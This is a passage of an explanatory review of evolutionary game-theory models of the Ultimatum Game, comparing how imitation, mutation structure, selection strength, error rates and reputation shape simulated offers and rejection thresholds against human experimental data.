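Within each run, the agents converge on a single offer and a single threshold, so ranges such as 0.42 to 0.54 describe differences between runs rather than between agents in the same run. With the same cost of living, one population might settle on an offer of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.18, and another on an offer of 0.52 and a threshold of 0.27.

Griffin and colleagues proved that, under their version of the averaging rule, strategies converge if there is a lasting leader, even if the ranking below the leader keeps changing. They could not prove that strategies always converge, and left two conjectures about this open. A lasting leader is more likely when players are ranked by accumulated savings than by current payoffs, because one bad round rarely wipes out a large lead.

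After the strategies converge, luck may still change which agent is wealthiest, but this no longer matters because the new leader has the same strategy as the old one.

The equations allow any common offer and threshold between 0 and 1 to persist, unless the population refuses its own offers and so earns nothing. Where a run ends depends on which players got rich while strategies still differed, so two runs with identical rules can produce different norms by chance alone.

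These norms are usually not Nash equilibria. In a population that plays (0.43, 0.20), an agent that offered only 0.20 would earn an average of 0.115 more per round. But no agent makes such an offer for others to copy, so the gap between offers and thresholds persists.

### Different starting thresholds

The results so far depend on a starting population in which half of the agents would refuse an equal split. To find the best first offer when responders are less demanding, suppose that thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *a*. A fraction *p*/*a* of responders accept an offer of *p* below *a*, so it earns the proposer *p*(1 − *p*)/*a* on average. All responders accept an offer above *a*, which earns the proposer 1 − *p*, so a proposer gains nothing by offering more than *a*.

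If *a* is below one half, *p*(1 − *p*)/*a* rises until *p* reaches *a*, so the best first offer is *a*. If *a* is one half or more, the best offer is one half.

| Highest starting threshold *a* | Best first offer | Accepted by | Earned per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.9 |

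With starting thresholds between 0 and 0.1, the best first offer is only 10 percent. When thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the equal split is the best first offer only because many agents start out demanding at least half. The even spread therefore builds in the demanding responders whose existence an explanation of human offers has to account for, although one can defend it as not favouring any threshold.

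The even spread of starting offers also matters because their average is one half, and blending strategies tends to keep offers near the middle even if success plays little part in whom agents copy. One half is also the most profitable first offer, so it is hard to separate the effects of blending and profit in these simulations. A more informative test would start with offers between 0 and 1 but thresholds only between 0 and 0.2. If early profits determine the norm, offers should fall to around 0.2, whereas blending alone would keep them near 0.5. Chen and colleagues varied the starting savings but reported no runs with different starting strategies.

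The thresholds provide somewhat better evidence that success matters. Their average also starts at 0.5, and blending alone would leave it there. But it falls to about 0.2, so agents learned to accept lower offers.

### Comparison with human figures

Chen and colleagues posted their preprint in September 2020 and revised it in November. In the revision, they compare their overall mean offer and rejection rate with the human averages reported by Oosterbeek and colleagues, which are 40.41 percent and 16 percent. The simulated mean offer of 0.43 is close to the human one, but it is an average over costs of living from 0.05 to 0.5, and a different selection of costs would have changed it. At *k* = 0.4, most runs ended with offers below the human average, and at *k* = 0.1 nearly all ended above it.

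The second comparison, between a mean threshold of 0.20 and a rejection rate of 16 percent, is not valid because it sets a share of the sum against a fraction of offers. In a settled population where everyone offers 0.43 and accepts 0.20 or more, for example, the rejection rate is zero. The human counterpart of the simulated 0.20 is the mean threshold of 0.271 from the meta-analyses that Schank and Miller compiled. The model therefore produces thresholds that are somewhat too low, and it does not reproduce the continuing rejections at all.

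The preprint also compares the simulated decline in offers with national income, though with some reservations. The accepted version, which Chen and colleagues published in *Physica A* in December 2021, omits both comparisons. National income is an awkward stand-in for *k*, which measures living costs relative to what agents can earn. Prices tend to be higher in rich countries, but people there usually find it easier to pay for necessities. The model could therefore imply either lower or higher offers in rich countries, depending on which of these matters more.

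The data do not show a strong relationship in either direction. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that offers were about 1.5 percentage points lower for each additional 10,000 dollars of income per head, but the standard error was 1 point, so the difference could be due to chance. In the simulations, the middle of the range of offers falls by about 13 points as *k* rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

*Social preferences across different populations* (Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2021) examined the question again with 96 results from the Ultimatum Game. An earlier conference version gave predicted offers of about 42 percent for the least developed countries and 38 percent for the most developed, using a development scale that combined income, poverty and a general index of human development. On another scale, based on how easy it is to do business, the two predictions were practically the same. Experiments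 in poorer countries more often took place outside a laboratory, and once the analysis allowed for this, offers no longer varied significantly with development.

The size of the sum allows a more direct comparison. Since *k* is a fraction of the sum, raising the sum while living costs stay the same lowers *k*, which leads to higher offers in the simulations. In experiments, however, offers are slightly lower when the sum is larger relative to national income. Participants presumably bring their habits of sharing from daily life rather than forming them during one game, so this result does not refute the model, but it does not support the effect of the cost of living either.

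### A longer simulation with copying errors

Chen and colleagues describe no mutation in their model, and a run lasts only a few hundred rounds.

A related model has neither restriction. Krakovská and Hanel (2025), in *More Than Opinions*, simulated populations that start with 250 agents and can grow or shrink. In the version closest to that of Chen and colleagues, agents choose partners at random from the whole population, and the proposer is also picked at random. Agents divide food, pay a fixed cost of living and die of hunger or old age. They do not imitate each other. Instead, a child inherits its offer and threshold from one of its parents, with random errors of at most 0.005. Each run lasts two million rounds.

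The surviving populations ended up with offers of only 3 to 9 percent, even though the cost of living was low. Each agent plays about two games per round, each for 5 units of food, and uses 1 unit to live. This corresponds roughly to *k* = 0.1 when food is plentiful, though stored food also decays. At that cost of living, nearly all populations in Chen and colleagues' model settled on offers above 40 percent.

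The two models differ in more than copying errors. In the newer one, two agents can have a child only after they agree on a division, so a responder who refuses loses a chance to reproduce as well as a share of the food. This puts additional pressure on thresholds. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the fall in offers is due to errors or to the much longer runs, but it shows that random meetings, the need for food and death are not enough to keep offers high.

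Krakovská and Hanel also found that low offers can threaten a whole population. In one version, the agent with more stored food was more likely to propose. If agents could reproduce from birth, only five of 20 populations survived, and if they had to reach the age of 15 first, none did. The poorer agents mostly had to respond and live on the few percent that others offered them. With random roles, by contrast, everybody proposes about half the time, and a population can live on tiny offers as well as on equal ones. The cost of living in Chen and colleagues' model therefore does not favour populations that share more equally.

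## What happens when new strategies keep appearing

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a population can keep an offer of 43 percent and a threshold of 20 percent because no agent tries a lower offer. With mutation, new strategies appear by error or experiment, and these can include lower offers. In a well-mixed population, offers and thresholds then tend to fall. How far they fall depends mainly on which new strategies appear and on how strongly earnings affect copying.

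### How a generous norm erodes

Suppose everybody offers 0.43 and accepts 0.20 or more, and one agent starts offering 0.30 by mistake. Everyone accepts, so this agent keeps 0.70 of the sum instead of 0.57 when it proposes, and others copy it. While every offer is accepted, imitation doesn't favor any threshold, but errors spread the thresholds out a little. When offers fall to around 0.20, the responders with the highest thresholds refuse some of them and earn less than the others, so high thresholds become rarer. Lower offers are then more likely to be accepted, and offers fall again.

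*A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game* (Page and Nowak, 2001) simulates this process with 100 agents. Each agent plays all the others in both roles and has offspring in proportion to its payoff. The offspring inherit its offer and threshold with random errors of at most 0.005. Although strategies start anywhere between 0 and 1, the average offer and average threshold both end up close to zero. The average threshold stays slightly positive because errors keep producing some positive thresholds, and the average offer stays near the highest threshold in the population. Offers settle at similarly low levels in Krakovská and Hanel's simulations, which use errors of the same size.

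Page and Nowak also calculated the direction of change for a population whose offers and thresholds lie in narrow bands. Where the bands overlap, an agent that raises its offer slightly gains 1 − *p* from each additional responder who accepts, and an agent that lowers its threshold slightly gains *q* from each additional offer it accepts. When offers and thresholds are both around 0.4, the upward pressure on offers is about 0.6 and the downward pressure on thresholds is about 0.4. When both are around 0.1, the pressures are about 0.9 and 0.1. Offers therefore rise quickly until they exceed the thresholds, then start falling because nobody refuses them. In this calculation thresholds only fall, though more and more slowly as responders have less to lose.

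If agents must demand exactly what they offer, the population in Page and Nowak's simulation instead evolves to an almost equal split. An agent that slightly raises this single number, *p*, gains 1 − *p* as a proposer and loses *p* as a responder, so it benefits as long as *p* is below one half. Evolution leads to low offers in the full game because agents can accept less without offering less.

### A game with two offers

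Erosion depends on how often low offers appear. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) isolate this effect in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, using a small game in which two players divide a sum of 4. Proposers offer either 2 or 1, and responders always accept 2, but some refuse 1.

A proposer who offers 2 keeps 2. A proposer who offers 1 keeps 3 if the responder accepts and gets nothing otherwise. If a fraction *r* of responders refuse 1, the low offer earns 3(1 − *r*) on average, so offering 2 pays at least as well when *r* is one third or more. Proposers and responders form two separate populations, and each agent imitates within its own. If *h* is the share of proposers who offer 2, the replicator equation gives

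change in *h* = *h*(1 − *h*)(3*r* − 1)

change in *r* = −*r*(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)

According to the second equation, the share of rejecters can never grow, but it shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − *h*, the share of low offers. Suppose half of the responders refuse 1 at the start. The low offer then earns proposers 1.5 on average, compared with 2 for the high offer, so fewer and fewer of them make the low offer, and responders lose less and less by refusing it. The population can settle with everybody offering 2 and 40 percent of responders still ready to refuse 1.

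Such a population can survive one small disturbance but not an endless series of them. Whenever a few proposers try the low offer, some rejecters switch to accepting before the low offers disappear, and imitation does not bring the rejecters back. Once fewer than a third of responders reject low offers, those offers earn proposers more and take over.

Errors by responders can make up for this loss. Suppose a small fraction *u* of proposers and a small fraction *v* of responders choose at random between their two options. This adds *u*(½ − *h*) to the first equation and *v*(½ − *r*) to the second. At *r* = 0.4, imitation removes low offers while errors bring them back, and the two balance when the fraction of proposers making low offers is about 2.5*u*. These offers reduce the share of rejecters at a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 × 2.5*u*, or 0.6*u*. Errors by responders raise it at a rate of 0.1*v*.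 The population can therefore keep 40 percent rejecters only if responders make errors six times as often as proposers.

The same calculation for other values of *r* gives a required ratio of

*v*/*u* = *r*(1 − *r*) / [(3*r* − 1)(1 − 2*r*)]

The required ratio of responder errors to proposer errors is smallest at *r* ≈ 0.41, where it equals 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If the actual ratio is lower, the population ends up with low offers. If responders make errors ten times as often as proposers, the share of rejecters can settle at about 47 percent, unless it has already fallen below about 36 percent. A population of low offers that everybody accepts is also stable, so the starting point matters. As long as errors are rare, making both kinds a thousand times rarer doesn't change the result.

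The result also depends on the payoffs. If a successful low offer left the proposer with 5 instead of 3, at least 60 percent of responders would have to refuse it for a fair offer to earn as much. Random errors, which pull the share of refusers toward one half, could not maintain that many. Gale and colleagues use this argument to explain why people behave differently in the Best Shot game, in which two players contribute to a public good one after the other. In a simplified version, a first player who contributes earns 0.4, while one who does not earns 3.7 if the second player contributes and nothing otherwise. About 89 percent of second players would have to refuse to contribute for contributing first to earn as much, and random errors would not keep the share nearly that high. In experiments by Prasnikar and Roth, people played the Best Shot game roughly as subgame perfection predicts,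 which they do not do in the Ultimatum Game. Gale and colleagues' explanation came after the data, but it covers both games without assuming that people care about fairness in one and not in the other.

### Dividing forty units

In Gale and colleagues' main model, the sum is 40, and offers and thresholds can be any whole number from 1 to 40. The two populations are infinitely large, so chance plays no part, and 80 equations describe how the share of each strategy changes. For proposers, the equation is

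change in the share of offer *p* = (1 − *u*) × share × (payoff of *p* − average payoff) + *u* × (1/40 − share)

Responders follow the same equation with their own payoffs and error rate *v*. The first term represents imitation. Gale and colleagues derive it from a rule in which an agent occasionally compares its payoff with a randomly varying standard and copies a random member of its own population if the payoff falls short. The second term represents errors by agents that mistake the Ultimatum Game for a different game and learn a strategy suited to that game. In most of the calculations, this strategy is equally likely to be any of the 40.

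The table shows the offer that nearly all proposers end up making if every strategy is equally common at the start.

| Error rates | Final offer out of 40 | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| No errors at all | 9 | 22.5% |
| Responders err at least ten times as often | 9 | 22.5% |
| Both err equally often | 7 | 17.5% |
| Proposers err ten times as often | 2 or 3 | 5–7.5% |
| Proposers err at least a hundred times as often | 1 | 2.5% |

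Thresholds end up spread between 1 and the common offer. When the common offer is 9, for instance, many responders would accept less, but enough would reject a lower offer that making one is unprofitable. The average threshold is therefore below the average offer, as in human populations, but responders reject almost no offers.

Offers stay well above the minimum even when both populations make errors equally often, unlike in the small game, probably because offers can change in finer steps. A proposer who lowers an offer from 9 to 8 keeps 32 instead of 31, so the change gains nothing on average if just one responder in 32 refuses 8. In the small game, a third of responders had to refuse the low offer to have the same effect. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* connects the two games by identifying a smaller game within the full one for each equilibrium above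 the minimum, with two critical variables that behave like those of a separate two-offer game.

The equal error rates are only one possibility, and Gale and colleagues argue that responders should make more errors than proposers because they have less at stake, especially when offers are very low. They therefore let each population's error rate fall as the difference between its best and worst available payoffs grows:

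error rate = αβ / (α + difference in payoffs)

Here β is the highest possible error rate, and α determines how quickly the rate falls. In all 16 reported combinations of α and β, proposers settled on 9, and responders made errors about 2 to 3.5 times as often as proposers.

However, this result depends on the starting thresholds. Gale and colleagues also ran the model from 1,600 starting points, in each of which all proposers made the same offer and all responders had the same threshold. When the threshold started below 10, proposers ended up offering exactly that amount, even if it was only 2 or 3. When both the offer and the threshold started at 10 or more, the population almost always settled on 10, a quarter of the sum. Errors can therefore preserve a norm of up to about 25 percent, but they do not raise a population with lower thresholds to that level.

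The final offer also depends on which thresholds the errors produce. It is lower when responders' errors fall mostly near zero and higher when they fall on somewhat higher thresholds. But making up to 95 percent of all errors an equal split had almost no effect, because a threshold of 20 is so far above the offers in the population that responders who have it earn very little and soon switch. Errors support the norm when they place thresholds between the minimum and the common offer, since responders there earn nearly the same and imitation hardly distinguishes between them. Because the outcome is so sensitive to the distribution of errors, Gale and colleagues ask readers not to remember their results for the figure of 20 percent.

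Even populations that end up at the smallest offer pass through a period of higher ones. From an even start, proposers in most of the calculations agree on an offer of 9 after members have reconsidered their strategies roughly a dozen times, whatever the error rates. Where proposers make more errors than responders, offers drift down later. Gale and colleagues suspect that many experiments capture this intermediate stage, and they expect random shocks to bring real populations to the smallest offer after an extremely long time. They also suggest that people bring habits to the laboratory from everyday bargaining, in which both sides usually have some power. Learning would then start from generous offers, but the model's norm of 22.5 to 25 percent is little more than half of what people offer.

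### A hundred agents and weak selection

In a small population, unlike in Gale and colleagues' infinitely large ones, a poor strategy can spread by luck. Rand and colleagues examine how much this matters in their model with 100 agents and a birth-death rule. At each replacement, the newcomer has a fixed probability, called the mutation rate, of copying no one and instead receiving an offer and a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which is known as global mutation. Each simulation runs for 100 million replacements.

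With a selection strength of *w* = 0.1, an agent that earns nothing is only about 10 percent less likely to serve as a model than one that earns a whole sum per pairing. With *w* = 100, an agent that earns just 0.01 more than another is almost three times as likely to serve as a model. Rand and colleagues suggest that selection may be weak because the Ultimatum Game is one of many activities that contribute to an agent's success, or because agents find it hard to tell how successful others are.

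When selection is very weak, offers and thresholds both average about 0.5 over time. As selection becomes stronger, both fall toward zero, thresholds faster than offers. At intermediate strengths, offers average between 0.3 and 0.5 and thresholds between 0.2 and 0.35, which are the ranges Rand and colleagues take from experiments. The human averages compiled by Schank and Miller lie within these ranges. Rand and colleagues found that simulations could match the ranges at mutation rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with higher rates requiring stronger selection.

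To explain why positive thresholds do well, Rand and colleagues consider a population in which mutations are so rare that at most two strategies compete at a time. Suppose some agents play (0.3, 0.3) and the others (0.2, 0.2). Agents with the same strategy accept each other's offers, and each earns 1 from a pair of games. When agents with different strategies meet, the more generous one offers 0.3 and the other accepts, so the generous agent earns 0.7 and the stingier one 0.3. The stingier agent then offers 0.2 and is refused, so neither earns anything from that game. As a result, the more generous strategy earns more on average once it makes up more than about 30 percent of the population. Under strong selection, a newcomer would rarely reach that share, because a rare strategy of either kind earns less than the common one. Under weak selection, newcomers can drift to that share by chance.

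A more generous offer beats more strategies in this way, but by smaller margins. Rand and colleagues calculate that when selection is very weak and mutation is rare, these two effects balance at an offer and threshold of one third. When mutation is frequent, many strategies are present at once, and the best one is again to offer half and accept everything. The most common strategy shifts from the first of these to the second as the number of agents multiplied by the mutation rate increases.

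| Agents × mutation rate | Most common offer | Most common threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0 |

These strategies are the most common by only a tiny margin, because very weak selection leaves all strategies almost equally frequent. The average offer and threshold are still close to one half. The two-strategy example also leaves out the more accepting agents that cause erosion. In a population of (0.3, 0.3), an agent that plays (0.3, 0.1) earns as much as everybody else and can become common by chance. Agents that offer less then earn more.

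Rand and colleagues tested two implications with 140 participants recruited online, who stated an offer and a threshold for a game over 40 cents. If weak selection raises both offers and thresholds, people who find it hard to tell who around them is successful should offer and demand more. If frequent mutation raises only offers, people who regard others as inconsistent should offer more but not demand more. The answers matched both predictions. But participants only rated their own surroundings, and the measure of consistency was how accurate they thought first impressions were, which is a very indirect measure of mutation rate. Other differences between the participants could also explain the results.

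### Mutations that push upward

Under global mutation, the average new strategy has an offer and a threshold of one half, regardless of what the population was doing before or which strategies succeed. If the population offers 0.2, four out of five mutants offer more, and the average mutant offers 0.3 more. Selection lowers offers and thresholds, but mutation keeps moving them back toward the middle. According to Akdeniz and van Veelen (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2023), this bias is the main source of the results of both Gale and colleagues and Rand and colleagues.

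To reduce the bias, Akdeniz and van Veelen rebuilt Rand and colleagues' model with local mutation. A mutant's offer or threshold differs from its parent's by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction, and the model sets negative values to 0. A small upward bias remains near 0. The mutants of a parent with a threshold of 0 have an average threshold of 0.025, compared with 0.5 under global mutation.

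Offers and thresholds were both lower with local mutation than with global mutation at every mutation rate compared, so selection has to be even weaker for them to reach human levels. With local mutation and a selection strength of 0.1, averages reach human levels only at very high mutation rates. At strengths of 1 or 10, they do not reach those levels even if every newcomer is a mutant. With global mutation, averages always reach one half when every newcomer is a mutant, because newcomers no longer inherit anything.

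Rand and colleagues had run a local version themselves, in which mutants were most likely to resemble the parent, with a typical deviation of about 0.05 for a parent in the middle of the range. They described the results as qualitatively similar. The two findings are compatible because they address different questions. Rand and colleagues found that offers still exceed positive thresholds over a wide range of settings, while Akdeniz and van Veelen asked how high the averages are at a given selection strength.

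Akdeniz and van Veelen made the same change to Gale and colleagues' model, using a sum of 50 and mutations of at most two steps. Again, the model needed much higher mutation rates to produce the same averages. They also found that when global errors are rare and equally frequent in both roles, the original equations allow several stable outcomes for the same parameters. At an error rate of 0.05, most proposers can end up offering 15, 17 or 19 percent, depending on where the population starts.

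The problem also arises in other games. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reexamined two well-known results, one on reciprocity in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the other on costly punishment in a public goods game. When they replaced the assumption that every mutation is equally likely with other plausible assumptions, agents cooperated less in both games.

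Global mutation could describe people who try something completely different or misunderstand what others are doing, but there is little reason to think that such people choose evenly among all divisions. If the outcome depends mainly on that assumption, the model explains generous offers by assuming that newcomers are generous and demanding.

### Why matching the averages is not enough

Weak selection has a more basic problem, which remains even with local mutation. Without selection, offers and thresholds wander between 0 and 1 and average one half. With very strong selection and rare mutation, they stay near zero. Any average in between, including the one observed in people, must therefore occur at some intermediate strength of selection. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that matching the human average this way is weak evidence of what selection does, because the average of one half comes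 from the range of possible strategies.

Rand and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They point out that if drift merely moved the average away from a selfish optimum, the strategy closest to (0, 0) should still be the most common. In their simulations with a mutation rate of about 0.056 and intermediate selection strengths, between about 0.03 and 0.3, the most common strategy instead has a positive threshold and an even higher offer. Only very strong selection makes the smallest positive offer and threshold the most common. This is a good reply to the claim that only drift is at work, but it does not show that selection determines the averages, which are what Rand and colleagues compare with experiments.

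The averages also don't show what the populations look like at any given moment. With a selection strength and mutation rate of 0.001, nearly all agents have the same strategy most of the time, but that strategy may be almost anything, and its offer might be 0.8 at one point and 0.1 at another. An experiment with one group of people corresponds to a single moment in such a run, so different groups should differ enormously while the members of each group behave alike. In real experiments, however, individuals within a group vary considerably, and group averages differ much less.

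Akdeniz and van Veelen measure this instability by the variance of the population average over time. If the average were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 each time, the variance would be 1/12, or about 0.083. Under weak selection, the variance is close to that value when global mutation is rare, and it can be higher when mutation is local, because populations tend to stay at 0 and 1 for long periods. Frequent global mutation keeps the averages stable but spreads offers and thresholds within the population almost evenly from 0 to 1, which does not resemble human behaviour either.

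Offers and thresholds also move almost independently when selection is very weak. The average threshold is above the average offer nearly half the time, and during those periods most games end in rejection. This is not visible in the long-run averages, which differ only modestly. In cross-cultural experiments, by contrast, offers are related to what responders in the same society will accept. Akdeniz and van Veelen also object to the shape of the predicted threshold distribution. Schank and Miller likewise argue that weak selection and high mutation rates cannot explain all the human patterns.

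### The unequal cost of mistakes

Part of the original idea still holds despite the criticism. Mistakes reduce proposers' payoffs more than responders' whether or not mutation is biased, and the effects of this difference are easier to see without the bias.

At a mutation rate of 0.1 and strong selection, Akdeniz and van Veelen's local version has a clear gap between offers and thresholds, while the global version has almost none. Local mutation keeps most thresholds close to the average, so a proposer can avoid most refusals by offering slightly more than the average threshold. Global mutation scatters the unusual thresholds over the whole range, so a slightly higher offer satisfies few additional responders. When selection is somewhat weaker, local mutants last longer and thresholds vary more. Proposers then leave a larger margin, so high thresholds lead to fewer refusals, and the average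 offer and average threshold both rise.

Page and Nowak's result shows the same effect on a smaller scale, since their proposers also stay just above the most demanding responders. Their errors are at most 0.005, so the margin is tiny and offers remain close to zero. The unequal losses from mistakes can explain why offers exceed thresholds and why neither falls to zero, but they do not produce offers of 40 percent in a well-mixed population with local mutation and reasonably strong selection. Refusing a positive offer never benefits a responder in any of these models.

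### Learning from noisy payoffs

Mistakes about payoffs can have a stronger effect if two agents learn by playing together repeatedly. In *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game* (Zhang, 2013), agents meet in random pairs, and each pair plays a game with only two possible offers, the proposer's usual offer and the smallest offer the responder usually demands. Both agents choose at random at first, then judge more accurately which choice earns more as they play, until neither has a reason to change. They settle either on the lower offer, which the responder accepts, or on the higher one, in which case the responder would still refuse the lower one half the time. Whoever's usual amount was not chosen then adopts the other's. Mutations occur after all pairs have finished.

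The higher offer becomes the norm if proposers stop making the low offer before responders learn to accept it. With offers of 0.4 and 0.1, while responders reject half of the low offers, a proposer earns 0.6 from the higher offer and only 0.45 on average from the lower one, so it quickly learns to offer 0.4. With offers of 0.5 and 0.05 and the same rejection rate, it earns 0.5 and 0.475. The lower offer then becomes the norm, because the proposer has little reason to prefer the equal split and the responder gradually learns to accept less.

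In Zhang's model, any offer below 0.5 loses to a slightly higher one, and an offer of 0.4 beats almost all lower ones. Offers of 0.4 or more can also lose to some much lower offers. The average offer therefore rises until it reaches 0.4, then moves back and forth between 0.4 and 0.5.

Local mutation lowers offers in Rand and colleagues' model, but here it raises them when mutations are rare. If rare mutations are small, mutants that offer a little more keep winning, and the long-run average offer approaches one half. If they are global, a very low offer occasionally displaces a generous norm, and the average is only about 0.32. With very frequent mutation, the average is close to one half in both cases. Local mutation therefore lowers offers only in models where thresholds can erode step by step.

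Zhang's model prevents this erosion by starting each encounter with a one-half chance of refusal, regardless of what responders have learned before. In Gale and colleagues' small game, a one-third chance was enough to make the higher offer pay. Zhang justifies this by pointing out that every pair faces a new game, and that people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments begin each new encounter with nearly the same level of cooperation. But the assumption builds in the steady supply of refusals that the other models struggle to maintain.

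Proposers in this model also know what the responder accepted in the previous generation, so they choose only between that amount and their own usual offer. If they do not know this and can offer anything between 0 and 1, the same learning process leads to the smallest possible offer, which responders accept.

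## Three conditions under which rejecting low offers can pay

In nearly all the models so far, an agent that refuses a positive offer earns less than one that accepts it, and only errors or chance keep high thresholds in the population. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that such models cannot explain human behaviour, however well they match the averages. If refusing brings only losses, thresholds should become steadily rarer as they rise from zero. But in the eight strategy-method studies they pooled, more people had thresholds between 25 and 50 percent of the sum than below 25 percent.

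Responders who reject low offers can gain an advantage if proposers find out what they accept, if the lowest offer each agent accepts has to equal the offer it makes, or if refusals hurt rivals enough to outweigh the responder's own loss.

### Acceptances that become known

In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) begin with a game that has only two amounts, a high one *h* and a low one *l*, both below one half. A stingy agent plays (*l*, *l*) and a fair agent plays (*h*, *h*). A lenient agent plays (*h*, *l*), offering the high amount but also accepting the low one. Without information about responders, lenient agents gradually replace fair ones, and stingy agents then take over.

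Now suppose that proposers sometimes learn that a responder is lenient, and that this lowers the average high offer to lenient agents by a small amount *c*. As long as there are no stingy agents, a fair agent earns *c* more than a lenient one, whoever its partner is, so lenient agents can no longer become common by drift.

A fair agent loses *l* each time it refuses a stingy agent's offer, so fair agents do better than lenient ones only while stingy agents make up less than *c*/(*c* + *l*) of the population. If *l* is 0.1, that limit is one third when *c* is 0.05 and 9 percent when *c* is 0.01. Nowak and colleagues stress that even a very small *c* changes the outcome drastically, which is true when low offers are rare. A small *c* gives fair agents little protection once such offers are common.

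In a population of only fair and stingy agents, the fair ones spread once their share exceeds *h* − *c*. This is less than one half, so fair agents can win even when they start as a minority. They can also do so without information, though they then need a share above *h*. The main effect of information is therefore that it stops lenient agents from undermining a fair population. If proposers know every responder's type and offer lenient agents only *l*, the fair population is the only one in which every newcomer earns less than the residents.

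The full simulation has 100 agents, each with its own *p* and *q*. In every generation, each agent plays about 50 games as proposer and 50 as responder. Whenever a responder accepts an offer, a fixed fraction of the population learns the amount. A proposer offers the smaller of its own *p* and the lowest amount it knows the responder has accepted. With probability 0.1, a proposer also subtracts a random amount of up to 0.1 from its *p* to test whether the responder would accept less. Agents have offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherit *p* and *q* with errors of at most 0.005.

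Refusals leave no record in this simulation, so a demanding responder benefits only because nobody has seen it take less. Suppose most proposers offer 0.4 and one of them tries 0.32. A responder who accepts gains 0.32 now, but every later proposer who has heard about it will offer 0.32 instead of 0.4, which costs the responder 0.08. Refusing therefore pays if more than four later proposers would have heard. A responder with 49 games left can expect that many if about 8 percent of the population learns of each deal, but one with ten games left needs 40 percent. (Further acceptances would spread the news, so the true figures are somewhat lower.)

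Proposers respond to what a responder has accepted from others, so rejecting a low offer can benefit the responder even if the same two agents never meet again. Offers and thresholds therefore rise with the number of games per generation and with the fraction of agents who hear about each deal. When nobody hears, the average offer and the average threshold stay close to zero. As the fraction grows, both approach one half, with the threshold slightly below the offer. High offers and high thresholds evolve together, even though agents could have inherited very different values for the two.

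### Why the offers stop at one half

Nowak and colleagues allow only strategies with *p* + *q* ≤ 1. They justify this by assuming that agents do not consider the proposer's role worse than the responder's, so the share an agent keeps when proposing, 1 − *p*, should be at least *q*, the minimum it demands when responding.

The restriction matters most when proposers know a lot. A proposer who knows the responder's threshold can only meet it or earn nothing, so in effect the responder makes the offer. Nowak and colleagues report that without the restriction, full knowledge leads to strategies close to (1, 1), in which proposers give away almost everything. With the restriction, offers and thresholds that rise together have to stop at one half. Information explains why thresholds rise in this model, but the equal split at high levels of information comes from the restriction. In *Models of the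 evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game*, a review of 36 models, Debove and colleagues (2016) also point to the restriction's consequences.

Akdeniz and van Veelen's version removes the restriction and replaces the spread of news with a fixed chance that a proposer knows the responder's threshold. Each agent has a threshold, a usual offer that it makes when it doesn't know the responder's threshold, and a maximum offer that it will make to match a known threshold. A responder with a high threshold can therefore receive more than the proposer's usual offer, whereas in the original model information could only lower offers. Mutations are local and occur at a rate of 0.01, and the selection strength is 1.

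If proposers never know the threshold, the model is the same as Akdeniz and van Veelen's local version of Rand and colleagues' model, and offers and thresholds are low. If they always know it, responders demand nearly the whole sum, and proposers agree because a small remainder is better than nothing. Between these extremes, the average threshold and the usual offer both rise as proposers become more likely to know the threshold.

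Raising its threshold can benefit a responder even when proposers know that threshold in only some games. Suppose proposers know the threshold in 30 percent of games and match it exactly, and a responder raises its threshold from 0.20 to 0.21. It gains 0.01 in each of those games, which averages 0.003 per game overall. In the other 70 percent, it now refuses usual offers between 0.20 and 0.21 and loses about 0.2 each time. The responder gains overall if fewer than about 2 percent of usual offers fall in that range. For a change from 0.40 to 0.41, the limit is about 1 percent, because each refused offer is worth twice as much. Higher thresholds are therefore harder to sustain, but proposers have their own reason to keep usual offers above most thresholds, so responders have few offers to refuse.

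The average usual offer stays above the average threshold throughout each run if the chance of observation is at most 0.7. At 0.8 and above, proposers use their usual offer so rarely that selection hardly affects it, and its average sometimes drifts below the average threshold.

In this version, thresholds can rise past one half. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect real thresholds to stay below one half because they think the structure of the game makes commitment easier for proposers than for responders. This is plausible, since the proposer moves first, but their simulations do not include this difference.

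### Refusal as commitment

Akdeniz and van Veelen describe the mechanism in both models as commitment. A responder that refuses an offer of 20 percent still loses that 20 percent, but it gains from being willing to refuse if proposers can tell that it is. It would do even better by secretly accepting every low offer while proposers still believed it had a high threshold, but they would eventually have no reason to believe this.

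Proposers can learn a responder's threshold through reputation or by recognising a demanding person before the game starts. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues in which people had some success predicting rejections in the second way. Demanding responders benefit when proposers recognise them, whereas unusually lenient ones benefit from hiding their thresholds. The chance that a proposer observes a responder's threshold should therefore evolve along with the strategies, but both models keep it fixed.

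Some experimental results fit this explanation. Blount found that rejection rates depend on whether a person or a computer makes the offer, and Falk and colleagues found that they depend on which other divisions the proposer could have chosen. A commitment to refuse unfair proposers should depend on whether the proposer is responsible for the offer, while a simple dislike of unequal amounts would lead to the same refusals in every case. But these results do not show that reputation or recognition produced the commitment.

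In an anonymous experiment, the proposer knows nothing about the responder, and nobody later learns what the responder accepted. We have to assume that people refuse offers there out of a habit or an emotion they bring from situations in which others could observe them. Akdeniz and van Veelen's results make this assumption somewhat more plausible, because in their model even proposers who know nothing about their partner make sizable offers, as long as other proposers are sometimes informed.

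### One number for both roles

In another group of models, each agent has a single number for both roles, so that *p* = *q*. Modellers often call this empathy, because the agent offers the least it would accept in the other player's place. Page and Nowak found that such agents evolve to an almost equal split even when pairing is random and nobody has information about responders.

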